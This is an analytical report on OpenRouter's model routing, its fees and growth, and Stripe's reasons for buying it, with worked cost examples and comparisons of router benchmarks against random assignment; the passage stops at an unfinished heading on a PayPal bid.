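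Switching to a cheaper model is riskier in a long conversation because the new model has nothing cached. At 20,000 tokens, a 500-token answer costs 2.25 cents from either Opus with the whole conversation cached or Haiku with none of it cached. At 40,000 tokens, Haiku costs one cent more. Haiku becomes cheaper again on the next turn, when it has its own cache, so a single switch can save money but frequent switching does not. OpenRouter therefore prefers to change the reasoning effort and switches models only when it expects a worthwhile gain. LiteLLM lets customers keep a conversation on the first model it used, but an easy follow-up question may then go to an expensive model.

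### Do routers choose well?

Researchers have tested routers against a single strong model and, more recently, against random choice. Early commercial routers did poorly. *RouterArena* (2025), a public ranking, placed GPT-5's built-in router seventh and Not Diamond twelfth, because Not Diamond often chose expensive models. Routers in general fell short mainly because they sent requests to larger models when a smaller one would have been enough.

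In January 2026 Li and colleagues compared several routers on 12,446 prompts, where GPT-5 was the best single model. At the cheapest setting that still matched GPT-5's accuracy, the best router cost 31.7% less. OpenRouter's Auto Router did worst, with accuracy 24.7% below GPT-5's, though Li and colleagues could not control which models it chose from. They reported savings only for routers that matched GPT-5, so it is unclear whether Auto Router saved enough money to make up for its lower accuracy.

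LiteLLM tested its own router against Opus 5 later in 2026. The router used fixed rules to divide requests among Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

| Test | Router: correct | Opus 5: correct | Router: cost per 1,000 | Opus 5: cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 prompts from six benchmarks | 91.8% | 94.5% | $10.47 | $17.57 |
| 8,399 RouterArena questions | 68.6% | 78.5% | $2.15 | $8.45 |

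LiteLLM describes the second result as 74.5% cheaper at 87.3% of Opus's quality. For every thousand questions, the customer saves $6.30 but gets 99 more wrong answers, a saving of about 6 cents per additional mistake. Few businesses would accept that trade. In the smaller test, the customer saved 26 cents per additional mistake, which could be worthwhile for casual chat but probably not for flight bookings.

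Savings also shrink on difficult work. In the 220-prompt test, the router saved 81% on school-level math problems but only 21% on the 20 repairs to large software projects, which made up more than half of the Opus bill. In a separate test on 21 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work done on a computer's command line, the router and Opus each solved 16, according to LiteLLM. The router cost $14.34 and Opus $19.74, a saving of 27%, though the sample was very small.

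Any mix of cheap and expensive models costs less than the expensive one alone, so none of these comparisons shows that the router chose well. If the travel agency picked 70,000 requests at random and sent them to Haiku, its bill would still be $990. A good router produces fewer bad answers than random choice at the same cost.

LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark*, which used 300 prompts and three Gemini models, includes a check of this kind. A judge model compared each router's answers with those of the most expensive model, so a score of 50% means equal quality. A program could also check the answers to 90 of the prompts.

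| Strategy | Quality score | Correct, out of 90 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive model only | 50.0% | 82 | $9.32 |
| Router using similar examples | 46.8% | 82 | $3.89 |
| Cheapest model only | 43.7% | 81 | $0.25 |
| Router using fixed rules | 41.5% | 71 | $3.89 |
| Random assignment | 39.2% | 68 | $3.78 |

The router that compared requests with labeled examples clearly beat random assignment, but the fixed-rule router did not beat it by a statistically significant margin. LiteLLM concluded that the example-based router's choices added value. But the random assignment used the same mix of models as the fixed-rule router, which relied heavily on a middle model that was worse than the cheapest one and 14 times more expensive.

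A fairer comparison would randomly send 40% of prompts to the most expensive model and the rest to the cheapest. This would cost the same $3.89 and should score about 46.2%, almost as much as the better router's 46.8%. Most of that router's advantage could therefore have come from avoiding a bad model. The cheapest model alone did nearly as well on the checkable questions for about a sixteenth of the cost.

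Wang and colleagues at Fastino Labs ran a broader version of this test in 2026. They tried six commercial routers at 14 settings on 800 questions, including coding, math, office work and tool use. For each router, they calculated how a random mix of Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5 would have scored at the same cost. No router beat the random mix. The standard version of OpenRouter's Auto Router scored 3.3 to 5.5 percentage points below the mix, depending on the setting, and its test version scored 2.0 to 8.8 points below.

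The routers barely responded to difficulty. Many sent nearly all questions from one source, such as a set of math problems, to the same model, whether easy or hard. Wang and colleagues trace part of this to the usual way of scoring routers, in which sending the hardest questions to the strongest model barely raises the score. They use the Rasch model, a standard formula from educational testing. It gives the chance of a correct answer as σ(ability − difficulty), where σ converts any number into a probability. If the strong model has an ability of 2 and the weak one 0, the strong model has a 46-percentage-point advantage on a question of difficulty 1. Its advantage is only 4 points on a very easy question (−3), where both models probably succeed, or a very hard one (5), where both probably fail.

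Wang and colleagues then built a router that did send harder questions to the stronger model, but it was no more accurate than the random mix either. Once they had picked two good models, a router could add little.

Their test used single questions, so it doesn't show how routing performs in long conversations, where a router can also save money by keeping track of the cache. They probably tested the August version of the Auto Router, since the settings match, and OpenRouter has since replaced it. Still, their result and LiteLLM's figures both suggest that choosing the right two models matters more than choosing between them for each request. The travel agency could find those two models with a round of testing. The models might well come from different companies, as Gemini and Opus do, so OpenRouter's gateway would still be useful to the agency without the Auto Router.

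## How does OpenRouter earn money, and how fast has it grown?

OpenRouter earns most of its money from a fee it adds when customers buy credits, so its revenue depends on how much they spend on models. Most published growth figures are in tokens instead, and the price of a token ranges from zero to a few thousandths of a cent.

### Plans and fees

OpenRouter's *Pricing* page and its documentation list these fees:

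| Plan | Fee |
|---|---|
| Free | None, but only free models and 50 requests a day |
| Standard | 5.5% of each credit purchase, at least $0.80 (5% if the customer pays in cryptocurrency) |
| Business | 8% of each credit purchase |
| Enterprise | Negotiated, depending on volume, prepayment and annual commitment |
| Own provider account, on Standard or Business | Nothing on the first $25,000 of use a month, then 5% |

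OpenRouter had not changed these fees by late November, two weeks after Stripe announced that the deal had closed. Its pricing page still listed the same percentages as in the middle of the year. It was too soon to tell much about Stripe's plans, and the founders did not mention fees in the promises they made at signing.

The 5.5% fee dates from June 2025. The examples in OpenRouter's *Simplifying Our Platform Fee* (2025) imply that customers had previously paid 5% of the total charge plus a fixed 35 cents, which OpenRouter called the Stripe fee. OpenRouter said the new fee would be lower for most purchases. The change cut the fee on a $100 order by 11 cents but raised it by about $2 on a $1,000 order. The old and new fees are equal at about $148, so customers have paid slightly more on orders above that amount since the change.

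The last row of the table covers "bring your own key" (BYOK), in which customers use OpenRouter with their own provider accounts and the providers bill them directly. A company that runs $100,000 of requests a month this way pays OpenRouter 5% of $75,000, or $3,750. The fee for the same amount in Standard credits would be $5,500. At $25,000 a month, OpenRouter charges a BYOK customer no fee and a Standard customer $1,375.

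OpenRouter calculates the BYOK fee from list prices, so a provider's discount does not reduce it. BYOK is still cheaper for a large company that already has a contract with a provider, and OpenRouter earns less from that company than from a smaller one buying credits. In 2025 OpenRouter planned to replace the BYOK percentage with a monthly subscription, but the current page still lists a percentage.

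### Where $1,000 of credits goes

If the travel agency buys $1,000 of credits by card on the Standard plan, it pays $1,055. OpenRouter adds no markup, so once the agency has used all its credits, the providers have earned $1,000 and OpenRouter has earned $55. This assumes OpenRouter pays providers the same prices it charges. If it gets volume discounts, it keeps more.

OpenRouter pays the card processing cost out of the $55. Stripe processed OpenRouter's payments before the deal, according to The Information's *OpenRouter Financials Suggest Steep Price For Possible Acquirer Stripe*, but the rate is not public. If OpenRouter paid 2.9% plus 30 cents, a common US price for online card payments, processing would cost $30.90. That would leave $24.10 for servers, staff and profit.

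OpenRouter probably keeps more than that. The Information reported in July that serving customers cost OpenRouter about $40 million a year, or 28.5% of its revenue. At that rate, OpenRouter would spend $15.68 of the $55 and keep $39.32. Companies usually count card processing as a cost of serving customers, so these figures imply that OpenRouter spent less than 1.5% of each payment on processing. It may have negotiated a low rate, or many customers may pay by cheaper methods such as bank transfer. OpenRouter may also subtract processing costs before it reports revenue.

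Stripe, which processes OpenRouter's card payments, has owned OpenRouter since November. Stripe passes much of the processing charge on to card networks and customers' banks, so not all of it is profit.

The agency's $55 is 5.5% of its inference spend, the money customers spend on model use through OpenRouter. Across all customers, OpenRouter keeps about 5% of inference spend, a share called its take rate. In *OpenRouter at $100M GMV*, Asplund of Sacra, a research firm that studies private companies' finances, estimated annual revenue of $5 million on $100 million of inference spend in May 2025. The Business plan raises the average take rate, while BYOK and any Enterprise discounts lower it.

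### How fast has token volume grown?

The early figures come mostly from investors, the press and Sacra, including Asplund's *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy* (2026). The weekly totals for autumn 2026 come from OpenRouter's public rankings, as reported in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026) and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The table converts all the figures to tokens per week.

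| Date | Figure as reported | Trillion tokens per week | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | About 100 trillion a year | 1.9 | Menlo Ventures |
| November 2025 | A fifth of the May 2026 figure | 5 | SiliconANGLE |
| Week to 24 November 2025 | 7.18 trillion | 7.2 | Yicai Global |
| February 2026 | 1 trillion a day | 7 | Asplund |
| February 2026 | 50 trillion a month | 12.5 | The Information |
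| May 2026 | 25 trillion a week | 25 | SiliconANGLE |
| July 2026 | 250 trillion a month | 56 | The Information |
| 19 August 2026 | More than 10 trillion a day | More than 70 | OpenRouter |
| 7–13 September 2026 | 127 trillion | 127 | Yicai Global |
| 5–11 October 2026 | 172 trillion | 172 | Chu |
| 16–22 November 2026 | 210 trillion | 210 | Yicai Global |

One of the two February figures is almost twice the other. The Information quoted the higher one from an X post by Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo Ventures. Neither source explains how it counted, so growth rates that start in February are unreliable.

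Stripe (2026) told its investors in August that OpenRouter's token consumption had compounded at 9% a week since the start of the year. That is about 17-fold growth over the 33 weeks from 1 January to 19 August (1.09³³). At that rate, 5 trillion tokens a week would reach 86 trillion, or about 12 trillion a day, which fits OpenRouter's "10+ trillion" from the same date. Yicai's starting figure of 7.18 trillion would reach 123 trillion, close to the total for early September. Stripe's rate is plausible with either starting point.

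Growth slowed in the autumn. Volume rose 65% over the ten weeks between the September and November entries in the table, or about 5% a week. At that rate volume doubles in fourteen weeks, compared with eight weeks at 9%. Still, OpenRouter handled 29 times as many tokens in that November week as a year earlier.

A single week's total can be misleading because one model can change it substantially. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, the most-used model, processed 65 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December show it at 77.8 trillion, down 28%, so it must have processed about 108 trillion the week before.

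New customers account for only part of the growth. Menlo Ventures counted more than 2.5 million developers in May 2025, and OpenRouter counted more than 10 million developers and companies in August 2026, about four times as many. Token use rose about 36-fold over the same period, so the average customer's use rose about ninefold, to roughly a million tokens a day. That equals 400 requests of the size the travel agency sends. Few people type that much, so most of these tokens must come from software that calls models automatically.

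### What do customers use it for?

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. Its five authors worked at OpenRouter or its investor Andreessen Horowitz. They used records of each request, including the model, token count, time and customer's billing country, but did not see any prompts or answers.

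The researchers identified the topics of requests using labels that OpenRouter had produced separately. OpenRouter ran a random sample of about 0.25% of requests through a Google program that sorts text by topic. The program read at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. The researchers dropped labels with a confidence score below 0.5 and grouped the rest into categories such as programming, roleplay and translation.

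With billions of requests, a sample of 0.25% is easily large enough. The bigger problem is that OpenRouter classifies prompts only from customers who agree to share data in return for a discount, and a bank or hospital is less likely to agree than a hobbyist. Long prompts are another weakness, because a 20,000-token prompt contains roughly 80,000 characters and the program would process little more than 1% of them.

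Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half late that year. The 11% figure is uncertain because consistent labels were available only from May. But request lengths, which the researchers measured directly, also suggest that programming grew. The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, and programming requests often exceeded 20,000.

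The likely reason is the spread of coding agents, programs that write software in many steps with little human help. An agent reads files, changes them and runs tests, and at each step it typically resends much of its earlier work to the model. One instruction can therefore lead to dozens of long requests. According to Menlo Ventures, the agents OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are built on OpenRouter, and many developers also connect the coding tools Claude Code and Codex to it.

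Roleplay, the other large use, made up about 52% of the tokens on open-weight models, which handled about a third of all traffic by late 2025. Users wrote stories, played games and talked to invented characters. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open-weight models suit roleplay because they often have weaker content filters.

OpenRouter's customers are spread around the world. North America accounted for less than half of spending for most of the period, while Asia's share rose from about 13% to 31%. English still made up 83% of tokens, and simplified Chinese 5%.

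The study describes OpenRouter's customers better than it describes AI use in general, because it leaves out companies that buy directly from a provider or run models on their own servers. It is now a year old. In a newer ranking of tasks by spending, writing software to a given plan or request also came first, with 16.2% of the November total, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* ("China's large language models extend their lead in API use") (陈, 2026).

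### The rise of Chinese models

The biggest change since the study is the growth of Chinese open-weight models. Their share of tokens was as low as 1.2% in some weeks of late 2024. It averaged 13% over the study's year and approached 30% in the highest weeks. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) puts the share above 50% by the summer of 2026. It also gives a share of about 2% for mid-2025, which looks too low compared with the study's average.

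Yicai Global's November figures support the claim that Chinese models handle a majority of tokens. Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese, and they handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens, or 53%. The Chinese share is probably higher, because that figure leaves out smaller Chinese models.

The three American models in the top nine handled 19 trillion tokens, or 9% of all traffic. The total American share could be higher, because another 80 trillion tokens went to models outside the top nine, and Yicai doesn't give their countries. Chu's October figures probably also leave out lower-ranked models. They show use of Chinese models rising 51% in a week when the whole platform grew less than 4%. If they covered every model, traffic on models from outside China and the US would have had to fall by about 26 trillion tokens that week. More likely, some Chinese models had just entered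 the top group.

Price is the main reason for the shift. Aubakirova and colleagues calculated that in 2025, after caching discounts, customers paid $1.94 per million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 39 cents for DeepSeek V3. The Information reported that some businesses had used up their AI budgets on the most expensive models and now wanted to send some of the work to cheaper ones.

Customers still pay for expensive models when the work is hard. In the spending ranking that 陈 reports, Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of spending on that leading software task, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came second with 10.1%. A person familiar with OpenRouter's business told The Information that the company often routes customers to closed models, particularly Anthropic's. So although much of OpenRouter's volume comes from Chinese developers, which exposes it politically,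 it depends on American ones for a large part of its fees.

### Why volume grows faster than fees

OpenRouter earns a percentage of the token price, so it earns less on cheaper tokens. At 5.5%, it earned about 10.7 cents per million tokens on Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 and about 2.2 cents per million on DeepSeek V3. A customer who switched from Claude to DeepSeek had to use almost five times as many tokens for OpenRouter to earn the same fee.

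Suppose customers use 10 trillion tokens a month at $2 per million. They spend $20 million, and OpenRouter earns $1 million at a take rate of 5%. Two things could then happen:

| | Tokens at $2 per million | Tokens at $0.20 per million | Inference spend | OpenRouter's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 trillion | 0 | $20 million | $1 million |
| Cheap tokens come on top | 10 trillion | 20 trillion | $24 million | $1.2 million |
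| Cheap tokens also replace half of the expensive ones | 5 trillion | 25 trillion | $15 million | $0.75 million |

Volume triples in both cases, but revenue rises by 20% in one and falls by 25% in the other. The effect of cheap models on OpenRouter's revenue therefore depends on whether customers use them for new work or to save money on existing work.

In their 2025 study, Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. If customers reacted that weakly to a price cut, cheaper tokens would reduce OpenRouter's fees. But this evidence is only suggestive, because the study compared different models over the same period and did not track what customers did when prices fell. Some cheap models may also have had few users because they were bad. The growth of 2026 suggests that cheap, capable models create a lot of new use, especially by agents.

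OpenRouter earns no fee on some tokens. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which is free on OpenRouter, processed 4.56 trillion tokens in a week in early December, almost as many as the weekly total SiliconANGLE gave for all of OpenRouter in late 2025.

### How much revenue does OpenRouter make?

The published revenue figures are outside estimates or come from unnamed people. Most give annualized revenue, a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Sacra's figures rise from $1 million at the end of 2024 to $5 million in May 2025, $19 million at the end of 2025, $50 million in March 2026 and $140 million in July. Sacra's company profile of OpenRouter gives $160 million for August. Growth averaged 29% a month from March to July, then slowed to 14% in August, though one month is weak evidence of a trend.

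Two other sources roughly agree with Sacra's estimates. The Information reported about $140 million in July, nearly three times the April figure, citing a person with knowledge of OpenRouter's finances. An OpenRouter spokesperson had no comment. Sacra may have taken its July figure from this report, so the two may not be independent. In late May, Menlo Ventures gave figures of about 50 employees and about $2 million of net revenue per employee, which imply roughly $100 million, compared with about $83 million based on Sacra's growth rate. Both of Menlo's numbers are round, and as an investor it had a reason to round up.

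Asplund's explanation of the growth is inconsistent with his own revenue estimate. He writes that token volume has nearly tripled since March and that revenue per token has fallen about 60%. Together, these changes would multiply revenue by about 1.2 (3 × 0.4), raising it from $50 million in March to about $60 million in July, less than half of the $140 million he estimates.

At least one of the three numbers must be wrong or have a different starting date. If revenue grew 2.8-fold while revenue per token fell 60%, tokens must have grown sevenfold rather than nearly threefold.

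Dividing the revenue estimates by the reported token volumes shows which is more likely. Sacra gave no volume for March, so the table uses the two February figures.

| Date | Annualized revenue (Sacra) | Tokens per year at that pace | Revenue per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $5 million | 100 trillion | 5 cents |
| Late 2025 | $19 million | 260–370 trillion | 5–7 cents |
| February–March 2026 | $50 million | 365–600 trillion | 8–14 cents |
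| July 2026 | $140 million | 3,000 trillion | 4.7 cents |
| August 2026 | $160 million | More than 3,650 trillion | Less than 4.4 cents |

Revenue per token fell by 44% to 66% between early spring and July, depending on which February volume is right. A 60% fall is within this range, but token volume rose five- to eightfold over the same period rather than tripling. Asplund may have measured the tripling from May, when he put volume at more than 3 trillion tokens a day. July's 250 trillion a month is about 8 trillion a day, or 2.7 times as much. The revenue estimates and the fall in revenue per token can therefore both be roughly right, but the tripling probably covers a shorter period than he states.

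The table also shows that OpenRouter earned about as much per token in July 2026 as in May 2025, before Chinese models made up most of the volume. The fall was from an unusually high figure in early 2026. That figure may be high because coding agents were using expensive models heavily at the time, or because the February token counts are too low.

At a take rate of 5%, July's revenue implies that customers were spending about $2.8 billion a year through OpenRouter, or 93 cents per million tokens, which is believable for a mix of Claude at about $2 and cheaper models at well under 50 cents. By late November, weekly volume was up to three times the August level, but how much that added to revenue depends on which models handled the extra tokens.

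## Why did Stripe want a model router?

In its letter to investors of 19 August, Stripe explained the purchase by saying that companies will have to manage their use of AI models as carefully as they manage money. OpenRouter's fees alone do not explain the price of more than $7 billion. Sacra put OpenRouter's annualized revenue at $160 million in August, and although the business was growing fast, Stripe then expected more than ten of its own products to bring in over $100 million each by the end of the year.

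### The investor letter

Stripe describes capital and "intelligence", its word for what AI models produce, as the two digital flows beneath every business. It grew by selling developers a simple way to collect revenue, and it now expects every developer to need an equally simple way to pay for and manage their use of AI models. Many developers would use both services, so Stripe sees benefits in offering them together.

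Stripe also makes the more ambitious claim that businesses should weigh the cost and return of every unit of model use, much as a shop owner might compare what $1,000 would earn if spent on advertising or on extra stock. It considers this worth the trouble because models are expensive, differ from one another and change constantly. For each task, a business would ask what the task is worth, which models can do it, who will pay and how long the payment will take.

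The delay matters because OpenRouter's customers usually buy credits in advance, while businesses that charge by usage often invoice at the end of the month. Suppose the travel agency buys $10,000 of tokens and waits 45 days for its own customers to pay. At 12% annual interest, the wait costs $148, more than a quarter of OpenRouter's $550 fee on the purchase.

In the letter, Stripe says it "decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity", though it names no event on that date. The word usually refers to a time when AI improves so fast, perhaps by improving itself, that nobody can predict what comes next. Stripe concedes that the term is fuzzy and uses it in a more modest sense. Long-run trends, including the rate at which people start companies, had turned sharply upward, and Stripe chose to plan on the assumption that the change would last.

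Because of this assumption, Stripe treats AI agents as future customers. Agents, like human developers, need services they can set up quickly and control through code, so Stripe thinks building for developers is largely the same as building for agents. Stripe already has products that let agents find services, register for them and pay. With OpenRouter, it can also sell them inference.

Stripe cites its own growth as evidence. Its net revenue rose 41% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and the share of revenue from AI and crypto companies was more than doubling each year. Of the 50 companies on Forbes's list of leading AI businesses, 88% use Stripe. These figures show that Stripe has many fast-growing AI customers, but not that those customers want to buy payments and model routing from the same company. The case for OpenRouter requires only that businesses keep spending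 more on AI and care what they get for it, and doesn't depend on a singularity.

### Metronome, Token Billing and Radar

Stripe had already bought or built several tools for companies that sell AI products. The most expensive was Metronome, which measures what each customer uses and works out what to charge. Sacra's *why stripe bought metronome* puts the price at about $1 billion. Stripe announced the purchase in December 2025 and completed it in January 2026.

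Metronome receives a record each time a customer uses something, such as 2,500 tokens or a minute on a graphics chip. It adds up the records, applies the prices, credits and spending caps in the customer's contract, and calculates the invoice amounts. According to Sacra, it can handle millions of records per second, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Databricks use it.

AI companies need this more than most software companies do, because every request costs them money. A seller loses $15 on a customer who pays $20 a month and uses $35 of tokens. Patrick Collison predicts in PYMNTS's *Stripe Completes Purchase of Billing Firm Metronome* that the shift toward usage-based pricing will be a defining feature of the industry's next decade.

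Token Billing has the narrower job of letting a business pass the cost of models on to its customers. SiliconANGLE reports that Stripe and OpenRouter had connected their products before the deal, so that the software measured and priced model use automatically.

Radar, Stripe's fraud detection system, started out catching stolen cards and similar payment fraud. Stripe told investors that Radar was also proving extremely effective against token fraud at many of the largest AI companies, but gave no figures. In token fraud, a thief might buy model use with a stolen card, or open hundreds of accounts to collect free trials. A shop that spots a stolen card in time can stop the parcel, but by the time an AI company spots the fraud, it has already delivered the tokens and still owes the model provider for them.

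OpenRouter has only a thin margin to cover such losses. At the costs The Information reported, it keeps about $39 from a $1,000 credit purchase. If a thief spends $1,000 of credits and the bank reverses the payment, OpenRouter needs about 25 legitimate $1,000 purchases to make up the loss. OpenRouter listed Stripe's fraud expertise among its reasons for selling, along with Stripe's large customer network and its data on how internet businesses grow.

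Concern about fraud may also have attracted Stripe. *The wrapper turned out to be the toll road* (Neely, 2026) reports that an OpenRouter investor argued on a podcast that token fraud would become one of the defining security problems of the AI economy. But Stripe doesn't need to own a company to sell it Radar, so fraud better explains why OpenRouter wanted Stripe than why Stripe wanted OpenRouter. In *The Robot that ate the GDP of the Internet*, the fintech investor Lex says that Stripe has not bought any major fraud-prevention company. He sees fraud prevention as a cost for Stripe and routing as a source of revenue.

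### One task, from price to margin

Suppose the travel agency starts selling trip plans. For each plan, an AI agent searches flights, checks visa rules and writes an itinerary. It reads 200,000 tokens and writes 40,000. With all of Stripe's parts in place, a sale would work like this:

1. The agency's app sends the agent's requests to OpenRouter, which buys the tokens and records their cost.
2. The app reports the finished plan to Metronome, which adds the price to the customer's bill.
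3. Radar checks the payment for signs of fraud, and Stripe charges the customer's card.
4. The agency subtracts the tokens and fees from the price, which gives its margin on that plan.

The agency charges tourists $3 and business travelers $20 for the same work, and it refunds anyone whose plan turns out to be wrong. We assume that 5% of the plans from Claude Opus 5 are wrong, and 25% of those from the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. Card processing costs 2.9% plus 30 cents, which the agency doesn't get back when it gives a refund.

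| Per plan | $3, Opus | $3, Haiku | $20, Opus | $20, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $2.00 | $0.40 | $2.00 | $0.40 |
| OpenRouter's 5.5% fee | $0.11 | $0.02 | $0.11 | $0.02 |
| Card processing | $0.39 | $0.39 | $0.88 | $0.88 |
| Average refund | $0.15 | $0.75 | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| Agency's margin | $0.35 | $1.44 | $16.01 | $13.70 |

Haiku earns the agency four times as much as Opus on the $3 plan, but Opus earns $2.31 more on the $20 plan. The two models are equally profitable at a price of about $8.44. A router that has only the request and the token prices can't make this choice, because the tourist and the business traveler may type the same words.

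Customers normally have to guess how much weight (λ) a router should give to cost, or pick from a few settings. In this example, the right λ is one divided by the price of the plan, which Stripe knows because it collects the payment. Stripe also processes the refunds, which give some indication of whether the answers were good. OpenRouter can't get this information from the requests alone. Neither company has said it will use refunds in routing, but refund data is one of the few things a payments company could add to a router.

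The method works only when a task has a price. A customer with a monthly subscription doesn't pay for each answer, and a company whose own programmers use a coding agent doesn't bill anyone for the work. Programming made up more than half of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025, so Stripe may have no sale to compare with the cost for much of this traffic.

### What exists and what is planned

When the deal closed in November, the agency could already have used these products to buy and bill for its trip plans. The combined view of each task was planned but not yet available.

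| Part | Status at closing |
|---|---|
| Buying tokens from many providers | Available from OpenRouter |
| Measuring use and billing for it | Available from Metronome and Token Billing |
| Detecting payment and token fraud | Available from Radar |
| Showing revenue and cost per task together | Planned, with no launch date given |
| Choosing a model by what the task earns | Suggested by the letter, but not announced as a product |

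In its release on the deal's completion, Stripe Japan wrote that many companies manage billing separately from inference purchases, so they struggle to see what each task earns and costs. It suggested that companies track model spending by department, product and customer, and connect it to revenue. It described the combined service as help that Stripe and OpenRouter would provide in the future.

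OpenRouter's November changes to its Auto Router did not add this link, because none of the router's inputs measure what the customer earns from the task.

Until Stripe launches a combined product, the agency can do the calculation itself. Its programmers could attach the same order number to the customer's payment and to the requests they send through OpenRouter, then subtract the cost of the requests from the payment. This would be a small job for a business with one AI product. It would be much harder for a large company with dozens of products, several payment systems and direct contracts with providers, but that company would also have to send more of its model use through OpenRouter before Stripe could show the full cost.

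Stripe didn't need to own OpenRouter for Token Billing to work with it, because the two companies had connected their products before the deal. Ownership gives Stripe more control over what OpenRouter builds and lets it keep all of the profit if routing grows. It also prevents a competitor from buying OpenRouter. Axios had heard in July that OpenRouter had "a wealth of suitors", and another owner might have moved OpenRouter's payments elsewhere or ended the partnership. Stripe's letter doesn't mention this risk, but the risk could explain the deal's timing better than the singularity does.

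### How analysts read the purchase

Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* (2026) argues that Stripe now serves both sellers and buyers of AI. Stripe already handled payments for companies that sell models, and OpenRouter serves businesses that buy them. Forrester thinks the combination could show Stripe which models customers use, for what work and at what cost, a record that many large companies can't assemble from their scattered cloud bills and invoices.

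Forrester also calls OpenRouter a control point because it influences which providers get the work. This is true of open-weight models, where OpenRouter by default divides requests among competing providers, but less so when a customer asks for a particular closed model, because the customer has already made most of the decision. OpenRouter is also small compared with Stripe's existing business. In July, customers were spending an estimated $2.8 billion a year through it, equal to 0.15% of the payments that Stripe's customers generated in 2025.

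Mike Ni of Constellation Research expects routing to become more important as companies choose how much intelligence to buy for each task. In the firm's *Stripe buys OpenRouter* (2026), he calls the deal a bet on taking part in the flow of tokens, as well as selling services to AI companies. He thinks models may become commodities without becoming interchangeable. If he is right, buyers would have many affordable options and still need help choosing among them, which would be the best situation for a router.

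Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, sees a similar bet. His colleague Andrew Sharp describes Thompson's analysis as about a future market of models and Stripe's chance at "Aggregation". Thompson uses this term for a company winning so many users that suppliers have to come to it on its terms, as websites do with Google's search engine. OpenRouter could plausibly do this to the providers of open-weight models, because those providers sell nearly the same product as each other and need someone to send them customers. OpenAI and Anthropic are in a stronger position because developers already go to them directly.

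Alternatively, Stripe may not need to make much profit from routing. Albergotti (2026), in *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion*, suggests that OpenRouter's business may be destined to become a commodity and that this is "kind of the point". On a $3 trip plan made with Haiku, the agency pays 39 cents for card processing and 2 cents to OpenRouter. Stripe has to pass on much of the 39 cents to banks and card networks, but it could still profit from giving routing away if this brought in enough businesses that use Stripe for payments. Stripe has not said that it intends to do so.

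Lex sees OpenRouter as the centerpiece of about $10 billion of purchases and investments, including Bridge for stablecoins, Privy for crypto wallets and Metronome for billing. He thinks Stripe is assembling them into a full set of financial tools for AI agents. His total counts Bridge at $2 billion, while SiliconANGLE reported $1.1 billion, but OpenRouter makes up most of the total at either price. He compares the spending to Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, in which an established company gave up a small part of its value for a strong position in a new market. He also sees a tension in the letter, which presents Stripe as a defender of small businesses against centralization while the company gathers more of the economy's infrastructure under one owner.

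### Are tokens a kind of money?

Casado, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz profited from the sale, goes further than these analysts. He calls tokens a "new, universal medium of value exchange". Money lets people specialize and trade, and he thinks tokens now do the same for AI companies. A company with a good legal research model, for example, could send the model's findings to another company's contract-writing agent, which would add its own work and pass the result on. Casado expects OpenRouter to become the network businesses use to exchange intelligence, much as they use Stripe to exchange dollars.

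Stripe has also compared tokens to money. In its announcement of the deal, Patrick Collison called tokens "the central currency for companies building with AI". An earlier Stripe announcement, quoted by Axios, described them as "increasingly fungible with money". Casado also quotes Will Gaybrick of Stripe, who wants moving between tokens and dollars to be as easy and safe as moving between dollars and euros.

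Ava Protocol, a blockchain project, replied that Casado has the relationship backwards because customers buy tokens with money. A company can spend the dollars it receives on wages or rent, but it can't use the Claude tokens it buys to pay its cloud bill or buy inference from OpenAI, and Anthropic doesn't receive tokens that it can spend elsewhere. Ava Protocol compares tokens to kilowatt-hours, which measure the electricity a factory uses. Lex reaches the same conclusion and expects that no one will price other goods in units of intelligence.

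Tokens also don't work as a common measure of value, because their price varies by model. In 2025, OpenRouter's customers paid about five times as much for a million Claude Sonnet 4 tokens as for a million DeepSeek V3 tokens. The amount of text in a token also differs between models. OpenRouter's credits are more like money, since one balance pays for hundreds of models, but they are prepaid dollars that customers can spend only on OpenRouter's services.

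Casado is right that AI companies can specialize and sell their output to one another, as in the legal example. But the contract-writing company would still pay for the research in dollars, or perhaps in stablecoins. Stripe's letter calls stablecoins the future "native currency of the AI economy", which is hard to reconcile with Collison's statement about tokens.

Stripe's case for buying OpenRouter depends on inference being a large cost that varies in price and quality, and on customers wanting to compare that cost with their revenue. It doesn't depend on Casado's claim that tokens are money. An aluminum smelter manages its electricity use closely because electricity is a large part of its costs, whether or not anyone calls electricity a currency. Taken literally, Casado's claim would even weaken Stripe's case, because if all tokens were as interchangeable as dollars, a business would buy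 the cheapest ones and have no use for a model router.

Ava Protocol thinks a better reason for the deal is that it could give Stripe a role in deciding what to buy, as well as in the payment. Stripe usually becomes involved after a person has made that decision, but software that uses OpenRouter can decide for itself whether a better model is worth five times the price. Agents could later choose databases, data or deliveries in the same way. This idea fits Stripe's other products for agents, but it is speculative. OpenRouter's customers often choose the model themselves, and its experience selling mainly inference may not help much with choosing a delivery company.

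### The failed bid for PayPal

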